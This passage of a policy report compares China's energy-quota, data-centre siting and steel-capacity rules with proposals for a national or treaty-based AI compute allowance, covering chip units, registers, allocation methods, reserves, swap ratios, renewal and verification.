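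The city did consider a data centre's purpose, favouring projects that served finance, manufacturing and AI. In 2023 it told the winning applicants to give priority to AI computing. But officials assessed purpose from contracts and plans. The published conditions set no minimum chip performance and did not require operators to record which programs they ran.

### The western hubs

Data centres were moving out of the largest cities before the national siting plan took effect. 中国经济信息社 (2020), Xinhua's economic information service, reported in March that centres used for storage were moving to the outskirts of big cities and to central and western China, where energy was cheaper. Centres that had to respond instantly stayed near their users.

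The result was a shortage of capacity in the east and empty racks in the west. According to Xinhua's December 2020 review, data centres used about 50% of their capacity nationally in 2019, but less than 30% in some western provinces. The industry expected the biggest cities to be short of capacity for another three to five years. Western provinces competed for projects by offering cheap electricity, at 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Guizhou and as little as 0.28 in Gansu. Industry insiders warned that local governments could keep prices that low only with subsidies.

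Energy quotas were one cause of this pattern, along with land, climate and electricity prices, but how much they contributed is unknown. Their effect on rents is also uncertain. Brokers forecast that the limit would make approved sites in Shanghai more valuable, but according to the city's 2021 plan, nearly 80% of its racks were occupied, which left about a fifth empty despite the rationing.

Under the national plan "East Data, West Computing", new large data centres should go to designated hubs. Some hubs are in the west, but one includes Shanghai's Qingpu district. No published rule seems to exempt hub projects as a class from provincial energy totals, but they could qualify for the same relief as other national projects if the central leadership approved them individually. Similarly, Shanghai's 2022 policy exempted projects whose energy use the central government had listed separately,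 and it did not mention hub status.

The western hubs gained more from the general exclusion of new renewable power, because a data centre that ran on new wind farms added little to the energy use counted for its province. With a PUE of 1.2 and all its equipment running, the Ningxia project would use 10.5 terawatt-hours a year. That is 1.3 to 3.2 Mtce, depending on how officials convert electricity to coal equivalent, compared with a permitted increase of 15 Mtce for all of Ningxia in 2016–2020.

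In July 2024 the NDRC and three other agencies made the siting plan a "rigid constraint". Hub regions were to get at least 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, and work that did not need an instant response was to move west. The agencies also said that a city should, in principle, plan no new clusters or large sites if its data centres had been open for at least a year but were less than half full. This rule most restricts western cities that built ahead of demand, including some in the regions the siting plan favours.

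### Efficiency and carbon rules in 2026

The efficiency limits have kept tightening. In 2016 the State Council wanted new large cloud data centres to have a PUE below 1.5. The goal for the end of 2025 was to bring the average for all data centres, old and new, below the same figure. For 2026–2030, Shanghai's government wants new sites to have a PUE below 1.25. The city's latest published conditions for new projects also require at least 10% green electricity and solar panels on half of the usable roof.

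*China* (Judge, 2025), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, finds that operators of AI data centres face the same kinds of demands as other data centre operators: lower PUE, more renewable power and more reuse of resources. Under MIIT's manual of February 2024, a company first examines its own site, and inspectors then calculate the actual PUE. Shanghai's inspection programme for 2026 covers every computing facility with more than 800 standard racks. The list of priority sites includes at least twelve data centres, several of them run by GDS and Baosight, alongside the city's steelworks, refineries and chemical plants.

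Carbon control changes which data centres are a burden to their province. None of the five main indicators in the new provincial assessment refers to data centres, so an AI data centre affects the assessment only through the fuel used to generate its electricity and the resulting emissions. Running it on coal power makes the emission and coal targets harder to meet, but running it on new wind power does not.

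Data centres' emissions are small so far. Han Xue, a researcher at a State Council think tank, estimated that data centres could account for 1% of China's carbon dioxide emissions by the end of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. But planners did not anticipate their growth. Teng Fei of Tsinghua University says in Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* that more than 10% of the growth in electricity demand in 2021–2025 came from unanticipated sources, such as AI, data centres and the manufacture of solar cells, batteries and electric vehicles.

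Companies are still building data centres in Shanghai. China Telecom announced a 290 MW second phase of its Lingang data centre in December 2025, according to Blackridge Research's *China's Data Center Industry*. This phase is nearly as large as all 16 projects on the city's 2023 list combined.

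## Applying these methods to a national compute allowance

Researchers who want to ration computing power have mostly borrowed from carbon markets and arms treaties. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs, modelled on the European Union's emissions trading. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would give companies yearly allowances for running their models. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties exchanged inventories of their capital ships and promised to notify each other of replacements. *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, is a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China cap their production of chips and robots, and companies bid for permits to build them.

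China's quotas add evidence about how officials and firms behave when a limit has to be divided. Whoever divides a compute allowance would have to choose a unit, decide which existing chips to recognise, set shares, keep a reserve, write rules for transfers, decide when shares expire and check the results. The comparisons with Chinese practice, the two worked examples and the recommendations in this section are this report's own. The section cites by name any published work on compute whose arguments it uses.

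### The unit

Chinese planners can add coal, oil and electricity together because each has a known heat content. Chips have several ratings, which are not always consistent with each other. Scher and colleagues measure a chip by its speed at 16-bit precision. The research group Epoch AI uses 8-bit precision in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at that precision.

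A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does, gets the same count under both methods. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed instead. A chip of this kind that matched the H100 at 16 bits would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty but as about half of one under Epoch AI's method. Its owner would prefer Epoch AI's method, because the same ceiling would allow about twice as many chips.

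Epoch AI warns that chips differ in memory and in how fast they move data, as well as in computing speed, so its conversions are approximate and work best for training. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* proposes a separate model for each type of chip architecture. That might track progress better, but an allocator needs a single scale, even a crude one, to add everyone's chips together.

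MIIT's conversion table for furnaces was so crude that a company could replace its furnaces, cut its rated capacity by a fifth and keep almost the same furnace volume. Whoever allocates chips should rate old and new chip models by the same published test, and correct the ratings when measured speeds differ.

Shanghai in effect limited its data centres' electricity, which is easy to meter, but the same number of megawatts supports more computation with each generation of chips. The most direct measure would be the number of operations performed. H100s already contain counters for these, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, although engineers would have to adapt them to enforce a licence. Until then, a limit on chip holdings is more practical because inspectors can check holdings more easily than use, just as they can check a furnace more easily than its output over a year.

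### Why an intensity target cannot hold a ceiling

An intensity target for computing power would have the same weakness as China's first energy targets, because the total can still grow with output. Suppose a government tells AI companies to use 20% less computing power per yuan of revenue, and their revenue doubles. Every company can meet the target while total use rises by 60%, since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. To keep total use from rising, the companies would have had to halve their intensity. The government could set the right target only if it knew revenue growth beforehand, and any error in its forecast would make total use higher or lower than planned.

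Growth in AI is especially hard to forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's computing power at about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If a company's output grew that much, it would have to cut its intensity by 94% to keep its total use from rising.

Bornstein and Bedi's allowances have this problem too, although they describe their scheme as a cap. A company's allowance would be

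allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

where output is the number of operations the company performs, the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation, and the assistance factor lets officials favour or penalise particular companies. If every company doubles its operations, the allowances double as well. Bornstein and Bedi point out that credit programmes, which reward firms for beating a baseline, do not limit total emissions. Their own formula doesn't limit total computing either, unless the regulator scales all the allowances down to fit a fixed sum. They also leave out training, because they fear that a cap on it would harm research, so a country with a ceiling on all its computing would need a second scheme.

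### The baseline register

Published work is most detailed on how to count chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed an international chip registry as a policy option. Koopmanschap and Barten find a register of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals they compare. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also describes one, which would start at the factory and log each chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use.

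Scher and colleagues would have countries register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days after that. Each entry would give the location, type, number and connections of the cluster's chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of owners and locations as feasible within a year. It also suggests registering data centres that draw more than about 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s.

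A chip register can start with sellers' records, whereas China's filed equipment list, the nearest equivalent for steel, depended on reports from provinces and firms. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to individual companies, and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Epoch AI worked largely from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, but a government could require sellers to hand over their invoices.

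The register should also record who uses each chip. The steel rules gave credit to whoever owned the furnace. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but rented nearly all of them from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. If a government divided an allowance by ownership, OpenAI would get almost nothing and would depend on what those companies chose to rent out. Dividing it by use would give OpenAI an allowance, but OpenAI would still need to rent nearly all its chips. An allocator could give the allowance to the user and require cloud companies to rent only to customers who hold one.

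The lower boundary of the register is arbitrary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that 100 high-end gaming processors have the computing power of about 33 H100s, so a very low threshold would cover ordinary consumer products. The AI Futures Project would leave these out at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the project suggests capping them, or redesigning them so that they can't train AI, if production looks likely to double.

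Dividing an allowance by existing stock gives firms a reason to buy more before the counting date. Suppose five firms hold 20 units of compute each, and the government announces that in six months it will divide an allowance of 100 units in proportion to holdings. If one firm doubles its stock while the others do nothing, it will hold 40 of 120 units and receive about 33. If all five double their stock, each will still receive 20, but the country will have 200 units and must switch off half of them.

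Few steelmakers could have built a furnace in six months, but OpenAI more than quadrupled its computing power during 2025, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A rush to acquire chips could therefore be large, although chip production would limit it. The draft treaty's 120-day register is for monitoring and doesn't set anyone's share. If a government also used it to set shares, it would start such a rush.

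The best remedy is to set a baseline date earlier than the government's first mention of the limit. Sellers' records make this possible, because a company can't add chips to a manufacturer's old invoices. It could still dispute who was using the chips, and a firm that had grown honestly since the baseline date would be at a disadvantage.

### Dividing 100 units

The State Council grandfathered most energy use in 2016. Its 276-day rule cut every coal mine's capacity by the same percentage, and the NDRC's energy budgets gave some users priority over others. The example below applies these three methods to an invented country with an allowance of 100 units of compute. Its users held 100 units two years ago and hold 200 now.

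In the first method, the government gives each user what it held two years ago. In the second, it halves each user's present holdings. In the third, it keeps a reserve of 10 units, gives the government user and public research all they ask for (14 and 16), and divides the remaining 60 among the firms in proportion to their present holdings.

| User | Held two years ago | Holds now | By past holdings | By uniform cut | By priority, with a reserve |
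|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, long established | 55 | 90 | **55** | 45 | 30 |
| Firm B, growing | 25 | 60 | 25 | **30** | 20 |
| Firm C, new | 5 | 30 | 5 | **15** | 10 |
| Government user | 9 | 12 | 9 | 6 | **14** |
| Public research | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | **16** |
| Reserve | | | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

Bold figures in the body of the table mark each user's best result. Firm A wants the old baseline, and the two younger firms want the uniform cut. Firm C would keep half of its present computing power under the uniform cut but only a sixth under the old baseline, which might put it out of business. The first two methods would give identical results if the government set the baseline at today's holdings, so much of the argument between these firms would be about which baseline date to use.

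Public research does worst under the uniform cut and gets four times as much under the priority order. It holds so little compute that a government can favour it without taking much from the firms. The same is true of a small government user, but officials who set the priorities can also increase their own share. The NDRC named four favoured groups of energy users without ranking them, which left whoever drew up the budget to decide which came first. The GAIN AI Act, a bill in the US Senate, doesn't rank the users it favours either. As ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips* describes, it would give American companies, start-ups and universities access to advanced chips before chipmakers could export them to China or other countries of concern.

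A government could also sell the units, as in Plan A. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that companies would find this charge harder to evade than a tax on existing chips, because they pay before they build. Ownership of the chips would stay concentrated, even if the state shared out the revenue. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances, because companies might otherwise move abroad. That risk is smaller if other countries have ceilings too.

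For a first division, the most workable approach is probably to serve public users first, keep a reserve and cut every firm's compute by the same percentage from a past baseline. As with China's energy targets, a simple rule needs less data and leaves less to argue about. Firm C's position shows the drawback of a uniform cut, and the reserve is the best way to reduce it.

### The reserve

China could exempt unforeseen projects from provincial energy limits and let national consumption rise. A country under an international ceiling couldn't do this, because an exempt data centre would still count towards the national total. Every exception, including one for the armed forces, would have to come out of the reserve. If the army in the example needed 12 more units and the reserve held 10, the government would have to refuse part of the request or take 2 units from someone else.

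The reserve is also meant for users that did not exist at the baseline date. If Firm C received all 10 reserve units in addition to its own 10, it would do better than under either of the other methods.

The government could lease unused units from its compute reserve on short contracts and recall them when it needed them. Customers already rent chips for short periods, whereas a steel quota that lasts only a month is of little use. These leases would suit experiments and other work that can stop at short notice better than a long training run.

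Christoph's permits raise a related problem. A developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute, and a careless one would need more. With hypothetical multipliers ranging from 0.8 for the most careful developers to 1.5 for the least, 100 permits would cover 125 units if every developer had the lowest multiplier and only 67 if every developer had the highest. Rewarding safety is sensible, but multipliers below 1 could let total compute exceed the ceiling, much as deductions let Chinese provinces pass while exceeding their energy limits. To keep the ceiling fixed, the regulator would have to set the lowest multiplier at 1.

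### Transfers and replacement

The effect of MIIT's 1.5:1 swap ratio on computing power would depend on the unit used to measure capacity. In an invented example, a company retires 1,500 old chips that each do one unit of work. Each new chip does three times as much work and uses twice as much electricity.

| Officials apply the 1.5:1 ratio to | New chips allowed | Computing power before | Computing power after | Change |
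|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | +100% |
| Electricity | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | None |
| Throughput | 333 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −33% |

Suppose a rule requires 1.5 units of old capacity to be retired for each new unit, and a new chip is three times as fast as an old one. A swap then doubles computing power if the rule counts chips, but cuts it by a third if the rule counts throughput, the rate at which the chips can work. In general, if a new chip is *s* times as fast as an old one and the swap ratio is *r*, a swap counted in chips multiplies computing power by *s*/*r*. To get a one-third cut while counting chips, officials would need a ratio of 4.5:1, and would have to change it with every new generation.

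Like rated steel capacity, throughput leaves out how much the owner uses the equipment. If the old chips were busy 40% of the time and the new ones run constantly, the work done rises from 600 to 1,000 units even under the strictest version of the swap. MIIT's new test of how much a steelmaker uses its plant would be easy to cheat if applied to chips. A steelmaker that wants to look busy has to buy ore and coal and find someone to take the steel, but a data centre owner only has to pay for the electricity to run pointless calculations. An allocator would have to check for paying customers or records of real work as well as reading the usage counters.

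The rules would also have to cover selling chips, selling permits and renting time on someone else's chips. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone moves AI chips. This seems reasonable for hardware but far too slow for rentals. Cloud companies could instead report each customer's rentals periodically, as long as the customer stayed within its allowance.

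Trade in permits could move computing power to the users who value it most, but only if permits are scarce. Christoph recalls that European regulators at first issued too many carbon permits and prices crashed, and few firms seem to have been short of quota in China's energy pilots either. Setting the allowance well below present holdings would avoid this, but a rich company might then buy permits mainly to keep them from its rivals. MIIT is ending trade in steel capacity between separate firms partly because of quota hoarding. Limiting how many permits any one company may hold and giving them an expiry date would be a milder remedy than ending trade.

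### Renewal

A five-year plan suits blast furnaces, which can run for 40 years, but it is too long for AI chips. By January 2026, Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from the newer B300 and less than 10% from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Scher and colleagues put a chip's life at a few years. Very short allowances also cause problems, as China's one-year energy quotas showed, because a company planning a data centre needs to know that it can keep using it. Three-year shares, with a third up for renewal each year, would roughly match the life of the chips and give newcomers a chance to get one every year.

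Renewal by recent use would reward waste, just as China's yearly limits on steel output gave mills a reason to produce more. Bornstein and Bedi's formula creates a similar incentive, although they prove that permits reduce computing. In their model, a company weighs better performance against a cost of *a* per operation, and without permits it performs

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

operations, where *k* is a constant that describes how computing improves performance. A permit price of *b* per operation changes this to

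*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)),

which is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as the operation itself, the company does half as much computing.

But the proof covers a single year and treats the company's allowance as fixed. Under the proposed formula, operations performed this year also raise the company's later allowances. If a company exactly meets the efficiency benchmark and gets no special adjustment, each extra operation eventually earns it about one more operation of allowance. The company therefore recovers most of what it paid for the permit and has little reason to reduce its compute use. An allocator should renew shares by auction or by published criteria that exclude past use.

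It should also define shares as percentages of the ceiling. Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, so the parties to a treaty may want to lower the ceiling over time. If it fell from 100 units to 80, a firm with a 30% share would go from 30 units to 24 without new bargaining.

### Checks

China's checks on reported steel closures could not reveal unlisted furnaces. Koopmanschap and Barten see a similar imbalance in proposals for AI, where most measures would prevent violations at monitored sites and fewer would find hidden chips. They expect detection to fail before the other parts of an agreement as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

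Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. To find those between 10 megawatts and the proposed registration threshold of 1 megawatt, a government would depend on sales records, electricity bills and informants. A proposed American law, the Chip Security Act, would add checks built into the hardware. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, chips could regularly contact a server to confirm their location, and exporters would have to report signs that someone had diverted or tampered with chips.

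Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. China's statisticians missed a much larger share of steel in 2016, when unregistered furnaces made about 7% of the total. An error of 1.5% is trivial for dividing an allowance within a country, but it matters more for enforcing a treaty. In a country with a million H100s, it amounts to 15,000 chips. At full speed, these could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about 19 hours. However, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on the scale of the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

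### What makes chips easier to divide than steel

Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. China had to deal with thousands of steel firms and coal mines, whereas an American allocator could settle most of the allowance with a dozen companies. However, each would have more influence over the outcome than a typical steel mill had in Beijing.

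**A national office could give shares directly to companies and public bodies, without going through provinces.** Beijing gave energy targets to provincial leaders because they could approve or block factories. But a data centre in Ningxia may work mainly for users in Beijing, so a provincial compute quota would be a poor measure of who benefits. It would also revive the old argument about host provinces using up their quotas on behalf of the whole country. Direct allocation would bypass the layers of local government where officials added safety margins to energy targets and overlooked illegal steelworks. Local governments would still control land and electricity, so a company could hold a compute allowance but lack the energy quota to use it.

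**Chips, unlike blast furnaces, can be used remotely.** *The Closing Window* suggests that states limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services, which would keep the chips in a few large sites. Scher and colleagues propose moving smaller clusters into bigger data centres and letting their owners keep using them remotely. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and users would lose little.

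**Chips go out of use within a few years.** A government that wants less computing power can limit replacements and wait, so it would seldom have to destroy working equipment. Data centres also employ far fewer people than the coal mines and steel mills whose workers China had to resettle.

### What makes them harder

**Chips are small and easy to move, unlike steel furnaces.** CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors. A domestic user could exceed a quota by smuggling far fewer chips.

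**Rented computing power crosses borders.** Suppose an American company owns chips in Malaysia and rents them to a laboratory in China. The chips would count toward the American ceiling if ceilings covered what each country's companies own, toward Malaysia's if they covered chips located in each country, and toward China's if they covered use. If each country chose the definition that suited it, none would count the chips. China's provinces had the opposite problem, because two of them sometimes counted the same energy. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out foreign computing power that Chinese companies rent, and its ownership data do not track where chips are.

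**Algorithms keep improving.** A tonne of steel capacity made roughly a tonne of steel throughout China's programme, but a fixed amount of computing power will train better models each year. Dividing a constant total would therefore still allow more capable models over time. Dividing up the large data centres would accomplish little if a dangerous model needed only the hardware of a university laboratory, which Astral Codex Ten warns might happen in the long run.

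**Outsiders have to trust the count.** Beijing could tolerate inconsistent provincial energy figures and redefine carbon intensity before reporting the result, but a treaty partner would treat either as possible cheating. The partner couldn't count a rival's chips without help. Public sources covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters by computing power in early 2025, according to Epoch AI, and coverage of Chinese companies was especially poor. The national allocator would therefore need a unit and a register that other countries had agreed to, and would have to let their inspectors check the register against the chips. In Plan A, the United States and China send auditors into each other's licensed data centres.

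The parties would also have to agree on each national ceiling before anyone could divide it. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, finds no natural compromise on robots, where China leads. Limits per head of population would reduce China's lead, and the United States would object to limits based on present numbers. American companies own most chips and Chinese companies own about 5%, so for chips Washington would probably favour limits based on existing holdings and Beijing would favour limits based on population.
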